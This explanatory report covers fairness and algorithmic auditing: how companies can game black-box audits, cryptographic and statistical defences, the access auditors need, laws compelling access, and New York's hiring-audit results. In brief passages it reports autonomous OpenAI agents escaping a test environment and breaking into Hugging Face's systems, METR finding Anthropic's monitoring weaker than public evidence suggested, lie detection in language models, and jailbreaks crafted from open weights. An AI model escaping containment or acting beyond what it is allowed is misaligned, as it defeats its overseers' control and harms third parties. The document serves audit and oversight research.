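The bound limits what a certificate can guarantee, though it is a poor forecast of what companies will do. In the example, a company could give 1,000 honest answers and later have a gap of 80 points. To rule out an increase of more than five points without other evidence, the auditor would have to check at least 4,250 decisions and know in advance which ones mattered.

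### Comparing the answers with private data

An auditor who has independent data about the task can check whether the company's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied an auditor who has a set of real cases and the correct answer to each. The auditor calculates the selection rates as usual and also counts how many of the company's answers are wrong. Too many errors suggest that the company has altered its answers.

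A company can pass a black-box audit without being fair if it knows what the auditor expects. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that such a company can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. The auditor therefore has to keep its expectations secret, which makes a public dataset a bad basis for them, even though it is the easiest to get.

The researchers simulated such audits using Minnesota census data, from which models predicted whether people had jobs, and photographs of celebrities, from which models predicted features such as whether the person was smiling. Across these tasks, simulated companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then increased the audit set from 100 cases to 5,000 and flagged any company that made more errors than the best honest model they had trained. The gap a company could hide fell towards zero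 for smiles, but companies could still hide some of the gap for the other tasks.

Smiles are easy to recognise, so a company that answers honestly makes few errors, and an auditor can set a strict limit on them. Harder tasks require a looser limit, which a dishonest company can exploit. Suppose the company's honest answers would be wrong in 10% of cases and the auditor accepts up to 15%. In an audit set of 400 split equally between two groups, the company can add 20 errors, enough to hide a gap of ten percentage points between the groups.

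The method also fails if the auditor's own data shows no gap between the groups. A company that alters its answers to equalise the groups then brings those answers closer to what the auditor expects, so the changes don't look suspicious. In hiring, the auditor may have no suitable data, because the correct answers for rejected applicants are unknown.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated cheating by applying standard methods for making a model fairer to the auditor's cases only. A company that can produce fair-looking answers for an auditor could often produce them for its users too, if it were willing to accept the trade-offs.

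### Comparing the answers with what users get

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen compared the cars' emissions on the road with the limits the cars had met in the laboratory, so they didn't need to know how clean a diesel engine ought to be. A software auditor can make a similar comparison by sending the same input through the audit channel and the product that ordinary customers use, or by checking the company's answers against records that users have donated.

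Unlike an error check, this test compares the system with itself, so the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer or allow for ordinary mistakes. If the software is deterministic and the company hasn't changed it, every pair of answers should match, and even one mismatch needs an explanation.

In principle an auditor can work without the company's cooperation, but needs a way to use the product without attracting attention. That is easier with a social network than with hiring software, since applicants normally see only an invitation or a rejection, not their score. The company may also recognise test users, as TikTok sometimes did. Sending the queries one at a time among ordinary traffic makes them harder to identify than handing over the whole audit set at once.

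A mismatch doesn't prove that the company cheated. It may have updated the software between the two queries, or the output may vary at random or depend on the user's history. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. They also mention that errors in data Facebook supplied to researchers undermined published academic work. An auditor can rule out some innocent explanations by sending both queries at nearly the same time and repeating them, but may need the company's version records to rule out the rest.

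The auditor also has to choose a second source that the company doesn't control. Meta ran its Ad Library and knew what people searched for there, so the library wasn't the independent view of Meta's advertising that it appeared to be. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA announced that it would add screening for software that cheats emissions tests to its compliance programme, so carmakers could no longer expect only the standard test.

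### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to keep the company from knowing which answers the auditor will check. The auditor and the company first agree on a large candidate set of inputs. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a commitment, a short cryptographic code that would expose any later change to the answers. The auditor then secretly picks a random audit set from the candidates and collects those answers using private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

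For example, the candidate set might contain 1,000 men's CVs and 1,000 women's, and the software might shortlist 30% of the men and 24% of the women. The auditor again tolerates a gap of five points and will draw 200 CVs from each group. The company could reduce the gap in the candidate set to exactly five points by changing ten answers. But the gap in a random draw of this size typically differs from the one in the candidate set by about four points in either direction, so the company would still fail about half the time. For the best chance of passing, it would have to remove the whole gap, which takes 60 changes. With 40 check queries, the auditor would then catch the company about 70% of the time, compared with 18% when the company could see the audit set and changed two answers.

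Because of the same random variation, an honest company whose software has no gap in the candidate set would fail this audit about one time in five. The auditor would need a larger draw or a wider tolerance to avoid that.

Godinot and colleagues calculate how many changes would be enough for the company to pass with probability 1 − *δ*:

(*d* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*<sub>min</sub>)) × *N*<sub>min</sub>

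The new term under the square root is a safety margin for the random draw, and *N*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smaller group in the whole candidate set. The formula gives a sufficient number, but a company might manage with fewer.

The researchers applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card defaults, the COMPAS records from Broward County, and social media posts labelled for hate speech. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set, and the auditor had up to 50 check queries. In each case, the tolerance was half the model's true gap.

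| Data and groups | Changes if the company sees the audit set | Changes if it doesn't | Chance of detection, audit set visible | Chance of detection, audit set hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

(The detection figures are for 50 check queries.)

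Detection was least likely for the hate-speech data, where the gap was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets and audit sets with enough people from every group.

The real improvement is probably smaller than the table shows. The detection rates come from the formulas, not from trials against a company trying to cheat. The safety margin was also so cautious that no company could have met it in these cases, so the researchers assumed the company would remove the entire gap. The company they were modelling wanted an 80% chance of passing, and it could have achieved that by removing less. For COMPAS and race, an ordinary normal approximation gives about 94 changes instead of 156, and a detection rate of about 75% instead of 90%, which is only slightly better than 68%.

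The company has to answer every query in the candidate set and run the retrieval protocol. Neither should be a serious burden for software that scores CVs. Retrieving one entry from a 128-megabyte database took about 28 milliseconds in the researchers' measurements.

The method leaves more serious problems unsolved. The company still knows the candidate set and can change its answers for every candidate in it. It may also treat real applicants differently from the candidates, or the candidates may not resemble real applicants. Private retrieval prevents the company from tailoring its answers to the audit set, but the auditor still needs check queries from an independent source to find out whether the answers are genuine.

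### Proofs and sealed hardware

Cryptography can also tie the company to a particular model. The company publishes a commitment to the model, a code that in practice matches no other model. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor verify a statement without seeing the information behind it. For example, the company could prove, without revealing the model's parameters, that the committed model produced all 400 answers in an audit, so it could no longer change two of them by hand.

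Godinot and colleagues describe several versions. In 2023 Ali Shamsabadi and others designed a way to prove that a company had trained a decision tree under a fairness requirement. In 2024 Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and others designed a protocol for auditing a model without revealing the model or its data. In 2025 Olive Franzese and others extended the idea to data that a system receives while in use. This matters because a proof about the audited model is of little use if a different model makes the decisions about applicants.

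The company has to actively participate in all of these protocols, and the calculations can require a lot of computing power. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call the protocols more intrusive than ordinary black-box audits and say they have not yet been adopted. A regulator would probably have to require them, since a company with something to hide has no reason to volunteer.

A proof also depends on its input data. If the employer's records give the wrong sex for some applicants, the company can produce a valid proof of an incorrect selection rate. To be sure that the committed model made the decisions about real applicants, the auditor needs proofs for those decisions as well.

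Secure hardware is a less mathematical alternative. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs a program without letting the computer's owner alter it and can produce a signed record of which program ran. The company would load its model there, and the auditor would check the signature along with the results. This requires the company to use suitable equipment and everyone to trust the manufacturer. As with proofs, the signature covers only what happens inside the sealed area, so it provides no protection if the company serves customers from another machine.

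Godinot and colleagues also consider encrypting the auditor's queries so that the company's committed model can process them without the company reading them. This would remove the need for a candidate set that both sides know. But calculations on encrypted data are slow, and developers often have to adapt the model to make them possible, so the researchers chose to hide which answers the auditor chooses instead.

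### Dishonest auditors

All these defences assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when some auditors secretly work for the company. In its setting, several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, each have too few cases to audit a language model alone. To protect the people in its records, each organisation shares only four counts: how many queries it sent about each of two groups, and how many favourable decisions each group received. Adding up the counts gives the same result as one large audit.

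No auditor can check whether another's counts are real. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors tested a model that labels online comments as toxic, and the true gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was about 23 percentage points. When every auditor reported once, two dishonest auditors were enough to bring the combined estimate into the range that counted as fair, and a third pushed it past zero.

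Honest auditors serve different populations, so discarding unusual reports could remove accurate ones. A hospital with mostly elderly patients, for example, may get unusual results for good reasons. Biswas and colleagues instead divide the audit into rounds, limit how many queries each auditor can report in a round, and compare each auditor's new counts with its own earlier ones. An honest auditor draws its cases at random from the same files each time, so its counts should stay fairly consistent. A dishonest auditor that keeps adjusting false counts to offset everyone else's will be less consistent, and the other auditors give its counts less weight.

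In simulations with two datasets and two language models, this defence reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model with a large or moderate gap passed as fair. Models just outside the permitted range were the hardest to judge, because a small error could change the verdict.

The company only has to answer the queries, but it has to answer them honestly. Biswas and colleagues assume that it can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic, so their method protects against false reports by auditors but not against false answers by the company. They also assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate. The method checks whether an auditor's counts are consistent, not whether they are true.

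A group of auditors can outvote or outweigh a dishonest member. New York's law requires only one auditor, so there may be no other auditor's counts to compare with a false report.

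## What further access do auditors need, and can the law compel it?

An auditor could send the ranking software a million CVs without finding out why it penalises career breaks or whether real applicants get the same scores. To answer those questions, the auditor needs other evidence, most of which only the company can provide: decision records, documents, interviews with staff, training data, source code and the model itself.

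### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether a change to a CV changes its score | Whether real applicants get the same treatment |
| Decision logs with group data | Selection rates for real applicants at each stage of hiring | Why the rates differ |
| Documents and staff interviews | What the developers intended, what they tested and how they responded to the results | Whether the software works as they describe |
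| Training data | Whether the examples were skewed, such as past hires who were nearly all men | What the model learned from them |
| Source code | Hand-written rules and filters, and how the parts fit together | What the model learned from data |
| Model weights (its learned parameters) | How the model calculates each score | Who applies, and what the developers intended |

The types of access in these rows aren't strictly cumulative. An auditor with the weights without the decision logs could trace how the software scored one CV, but couldn't calculate last year's selection rate for female applicants.

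Documents can reveal a design choice long before its effects become public. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor using test accounts might have noticed the angrier posts, but one who had read the ranking formula could have questioned the weighting from the start.

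Interviews and incident records help an auditor check whether a company follows its own procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) classes both as "operational" information. For example, a vendor's policy might require staff to investigate every impact ratio below 0.8. Records of past investigations can show whether staff did so, which the policy document alone can't.

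Training data may help explain a gap, but it can't establish that one exists. As Cen and Alur point out, developers can train very different models on the same data.

Source code is most useful for rules that people wrote by hand. An auditor reading the code could find a rule that gives a score of zero to any surname with an unusual character, a failure that thousands of random queries might miss. But the code of a machine-learning model mostly contains instructions for using the weights. When X published parts of its recommendation code, the public learned that about half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user didn't follow, but not which posts a particular user would see.

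With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would change the output. The auditor can use these to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether a harmful ability the developer suppressed comes back.

### The case against relying on queries

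Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying a system can prove that it has failures but not that it has none. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but even if the answers match, an untested question might produce a difference. With white-box access, the auditor can train classifiers to detect a user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do so, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifiers, and Casper and colleagues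 accept that such methods are still imperfect.

Their second argument is that a black-box auditor can't test the parts of a product separately. Suppose a vendor adds a filter that blocks a biased language model's most offensive answers. The auditor sees only the filtered answers, so can't tell how biased the model is or what would happen if the filter failed.

White-box access can also help auditors find failures that are visible from outside. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the weights of openly available models to construct harmful prompts, then trying them on the closed models.

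Much of this evidence concerns attacks and dangerous abilities, so it is less relevant to an auditor who needs only two selection rates. However, Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased.

### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the outputs are evidence about the model the company actually uses. Black-box tests are also relatively cheap, reveal less about the company's technology, and still work if the developer switches to a different kind of model. Cen and Alur compare these tests to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

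The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a company that recognises the auditor's queries can change its answers. The paper itself lists manipulation as a remaining concern.

To decide how much further access an auditor needs, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The law first has to state its requirement precisely. For selection rates, it could be:

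*g* = |men's selection rate − women's selection rate| − *η*

Here *η* is the largest gap the law allows, and the software complies if *g* is zero or less. The law must then presume either that the software complies, so the auditor needs strong evidence to fail it, or that it does not, so the company needs strong evidence to pass.

Suppose the law tolerates a gap of five percentage points, and the employer hands over the records of 200 men and 200 women. The software shortlisted 30% of the men and 28% of the women. The observed gap is two points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. At the usual 5% error rate, the result depends on the presumption:

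| Presumption | What the evidence must establish | Result with 200 records for each sex |
|---|---|---|
| The software complies | That the true gap is above 5 points, which would take an observed gap of about 12 | Passes |
| The software doesn't comply | That the true gap is below 5 points, though it could plausibly be as high as 9.5 | Fails |

If the auditor presumes that the software doesn't comply, the employer would pass by supplying about 1,240 records for each sex, provided the observed gap stayed at two points, so it would have a reason to hand over more data. If the auditor presumes that the software complies, extra records can only create a risk of failing. Cen and Alur argue that New York's Local Law 144 gives employers the same incentive to release as little data as possible, unless the auditor presumes noncompliance.

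They also found a flaw in the city's rules, which call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify what the test should assume at the start. A significance test can only provide evidence against its starting assumption. If the software is fair and the auditor starts by assuming so, more data will produce a significant result only by chance.

The same method can identify when an auditor needs more than outputs. To calculate New York's impact ratios, an auditor needs to query the software and have information about who applies, because the law concerns the software's effects. An auditor may need more than this to check whether a developer has removed someone's data from a trained model. The method is less helpful for questions that are hard to express as a formula, such as whether developers acted responsibly. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access can't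 answer those questions, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest.

### Measuring what extra access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how much data it received and how large it was, using network size as a proxy for computing power.

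In the first task, the networks estimated the demographic parity gap of small classifiers. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the auditing network was reasonably large. Giving the network access to the classifier's internals reduced the error by only 1 to 3 points. Larger networks were also more accurate, but this partly reflects the design of the study, since an auditor who just subtracts one selection rate from another needs hardly any computing power.

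In the second task, a simulated company sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. It chose a similar input with the opposite decision to make the answer look plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditing network rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only the yes-or-no decision, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance. Adding the model's raw score raised it by 8 points on average, and access to the internal layers added about 11 more. The layer closest to the input helped because it still contained traces of the input the company had actually used.

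That brings the average to only about 69%, and the simulated company didn't try to fake the internal calculations as well. Access to the model made cheating easier to detect, but many false answers would still have gone unnoticed.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models. With 3,000 examples but no access to the internal layers, the same measure averaged 90%. Access to one internal layer raised it to 98%, or to 92% with only 100 examples. But on kinds of lies that the networks hadn't trained on, it averaged only 67% even with the most data and access. For one kind, access to more of the model made detection worse, possibly because the networks had learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

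The experiments support Cen and Alur's claims about selection rates and Casper and colleagues' claims about deception. The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial hiring software.

Other recent work tries to make levels of access easier to compare. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. Two auditors could both report white-box access even if one had two days and the other had three months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where they could rule out significant deception. The researchers do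 not yet consider the top two levels feasible.

### Three investigations from the inside

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. From outside, the spouses in each couple looked like matched applicants who differed only in sex.

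The New York State Department of Financial Services could demand records from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, read internal documents and interviewed people who had complained. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, because men and women with similar credit characteristics had received similar results. The couples weren't matched pairs, because spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, for example if one of them has only used the other's card.

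The records disproved the simplest explanation of the complaints. But the finding is based on comparing people with similar credit histories, so it doesn't rule out that women got lower limits overall because their histories differed from men's.

Inside access had a different effect at Upstart, an American lending platform. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, requested loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more on a $30,000 five-year loan than a graduate of New York University. This paired test showed that the applicant's university affected the price, but it did not show how the model affected Black applicants as a whole.

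Upstart then agreed to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The firm analysed real applications and found a significant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. It also looked for alternative models that would narrow the gap, which outsiders using the paired test could not have done because they could not retrain Upstart's model. The firm identified one alternative that it considered workable, but Upstart declined to adopt it, citing a loss of accuracy. The firm thought the loss might fall within the range of statistical uncertainty. The two still disagreed when the monitorship ended in 2024, and the firm had no power to impose a decision.

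In the third case, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report, which Anthropic also published with redactions, and did not test the model. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developer's intentions was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

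Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, and it has since given METR more access. In October 2026, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from this review, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether the findings depended on it.

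### Trade secrets, privacy and stolen models

Companies object that auditors could expose trade secrets, since a competitor could quickly copy a ranking formula that may have taken years to develop. This is a good reason not to publish the formula, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor bound by confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit them.

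In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues give it some support for measuring a gap between groups, but not for detecting false answers. Black-box access doesn't fully protect trade secrets, since people can use queries to copy a model's behaviour.

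The privacy objection applies mostly to decision logs, which can contain applicants' names, work histories and race. EU data protection law limits regulators to personal data that is necessary and proportionate for their task. The company can replace names with codes and let the auditor analyse the records on the company's computers, so that the auditor takes away only group totals. But totals can still identify people in small groups. If only one disabled woman over 60 applied, her group's selection rate reveals whether the software shortlisted her. An auditor may therefore have to give some results to the regulator without publishing them.

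Security is the most serious objection for the largest AI models. If someone steals the weights, the developer can't recall them, and the thief can train the model to ignore its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the risk:

- **Remote access.** The auditor writes analysis programs, perhaps trying them first on a mock model, and the company runs them on its own servers. The weights never leave the company. Some results could still help someone reconstruct them, so the company needs a way to challenge a request and someone has to settle the dispute.
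- **On-site access.** The auditor works in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear facilities on site. This allows more flexible research but costs more.

For an ordinary hiring tool, theft of the weights would mostly hurt the vendor's business, so there is less reason for expensive precautions.

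Restrictions can also leave an auditor with too little to work with. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Such terms may protect secrets, but they also let the company being investigated limit what investigators can find.

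### What the law can compel

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a regulator investigating an incident can typically observe a system's inputs and outputs but needs the company's cooperation for anything more. Several laws make that cooperation mandatory.

| Law | Who gets access | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform's independent auditor | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
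| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Data, and for regulators also explanations of how algorithms work |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | European Commission | Inspections, and access to databases and algorithms |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents and data for high-risk systems, and sometimes source code |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | General-purpose AI models, including source code |
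| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Information, tests, interviews and inspections |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's yearly auditor | "All materials reasonably necessary" |

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can enter a platform's offices, copy records, question staff and bring in outside experts. A company that refuses an inspection or withholds access to its algorithms risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and for access to technical interfaces, and ordered it to keep records of future changes to its algorithms.

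The EU AI Act lets national authorities see the documentation and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system, through remote access where appropriate. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. This order roughly matches Cen and Alur's advice to start with less intrusive evidence. These powers will be of little use against hiring software until the duties for such systems begin in December 2027.

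Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether the company complies, if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, so a company might dispute a demand for them.

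Outside evaluators hired by developers have a less definite right of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and Casper note that it doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Ofcom can require an online service to let it watch remotely while an algorithm runs or staff carry out a test. It can also have an outside expert write a report at the company's expense. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These powers concern illegal content and the protection of children and other users, so they don't extend to an employer's ranking software.

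New York's Local Law 144 gives the auditor no comparable right to demand records or code. If a vendor refuses to cooperate, the employer still can't lawfully use the tool without an audit.

### Illinois lets developers set the conditions

The Illinois law gives the auditor a broad right to "materials" but doesn't mention running the model, inspecting its weights or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that some of these are reasonably necessary, since the report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The section on audits doesn't name anyone to settle such a dispute.

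The text published by the Illinois General Assembly also lets the developer bar the auditor from keeping or removing materials. An auditor without notes or copies may struggle to defend a critical finding months later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start preparing security protocols and include them in auditor contracts well before the duty begins in 2028. Auditors would be wise to negotiate those terms just as early.

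The auditor's report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which gives readers some idea of how much the auditor saw. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of disclosure for all audits. But the developer may redact the published report, and state law exempts any unredacted copy held by the state's enforcement bodies from freedom-of-information requests.

### Researchers without legal powers

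Most independent researchers can't compel a company to do anything, but Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates an important exception. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask the regulator in the platform's home country for approval to study internal data on risks to the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. A platform can object within 15 days that disclosure would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

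The article also entitles qualifying researchers, including some at non-profit groups, to data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting such data themselves. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to create a scheme for researchers, but doesn't itself give them any data.

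American researchers have no general right of this kind and may face legal action for collecting data themselves. Christian Sandvig, who helped to classify the five designs for platform audits, and other researchers sued the US government because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under that law. Companies can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 after they collected data on political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had studied hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but the group still had to pay for its defence.

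Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that would protect researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. This would lower the risk of being sued for outside testing, but researchers would still need the company's permission or a legal right to see its decision logs.

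## What have compulsory audits found in practice?

Most public results of compulsory bias audits come from New York City, where employers have had to publish them since July 2023. About half of the audits that researchers found there contain an impact ratio below 0.8. But few employers have published anything, most of the audits are missing data on some applicants' race or sex, and some contain randomly generated scores.

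### The rules of Local Law 144

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 by 38 votes to 4. A critic told Fortune (2021) that the council had watered the bill down until it only required employers to obey existing civil rights law. The law is weaker than that in one respect. It requires a yearly audit and a public summary but sets no minimum impact ratio, so it doesn't require an employer with a bad result to change the tool.

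The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of real applicants. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data", which the city's rules define only as data that isn't historical. The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must give the group's size and selection rate. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, such a group could have 199 members, which is enough to detect a large gap.

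The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same ranking software and both give its score 40% of the weight in their decisions. The law applies to the employer that gives interviews and a written test 30% each, but not to the one that gives interviews 60%.

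Groves and colleagues (2024) report in *Auditing Work* that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The researchers read the law as excluding a scoring formula whose weights someone set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

### Few employers have published an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 audit reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

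Neither study could establish how many employers were breaking the law. An employer without a report may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, may have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the others are violating the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

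Employers with bad results also have a reason to keep them private. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and that a published audit could help someone bring one.

New York's law makes it easy for employers to keep unfavourable audits private, so the published results are hard to generalise from. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 of the audits contain an impact ratio below 0.8. If 24 of those 30 employers withhold their reports and everyone else publishes, a researcher will find 76 reports, of which only six (8%) contain a low ratio. Nobody knows how many New York employers have withheld reports in this way.

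Even published reports can disappear. The city keeps no public register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues dropped one report from their data because its owner removed it before they could check their figures. They found 25 reports from 2023, but 2024 successors for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool or skipped the yearly audit.

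### What the published audits contain

A report can cover several tools or jobs, so the 44 reports contained 116 audits. Gerchick and colleagues extracted the results, partly by hand:

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% |
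| Date of the tool's first use, which the law requires, not identifiable | 86% |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the individual ratios in the audits they collected were above 0.8. This is consistent with the 53% in the first row of the table, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.96<sup>20</sup>, or 56%. Some of the low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups, and the published summaries don't have to include a significance test, so the 53% figure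 is a poor estimate of how many of the tools discriminate.

The law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so the ratios above 1 are a sign of careless or inconsistent work. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the group with the highest rate was very small. In some reports, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

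Missing data adds more uncertainty. In some audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered those included. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their worst-case formula to the audits that reported the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

The figures show that many of the reassuring results depend on what happened to people whom the auditor left out, but neither figure estimates how many ratios are actually below 0.8. The worst case can't be true of every group at once, because the table counts people of two or more races separately, so a missing applicant can't count as both Black and Asian. The milder calculation still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group.

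### Random scores and other people's applicants

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which type of data the rest used. In some audits that used test data, the auditor invented applicants and gave them scores from a random-number function in Python.

An audit that uses random scores will almost always find no bias, because the scores don't depend on race or sex and about half of each group will score above the median. With 500 invented applicants in each of two groups, an impact ratio below 0.8 would come up about once in 2,000 tries, however biased the real tool might be. Running invented CVs through the tool would at least have tested it. New York's loose definition of test data is to blame, since bias tests don't require made-up scores.

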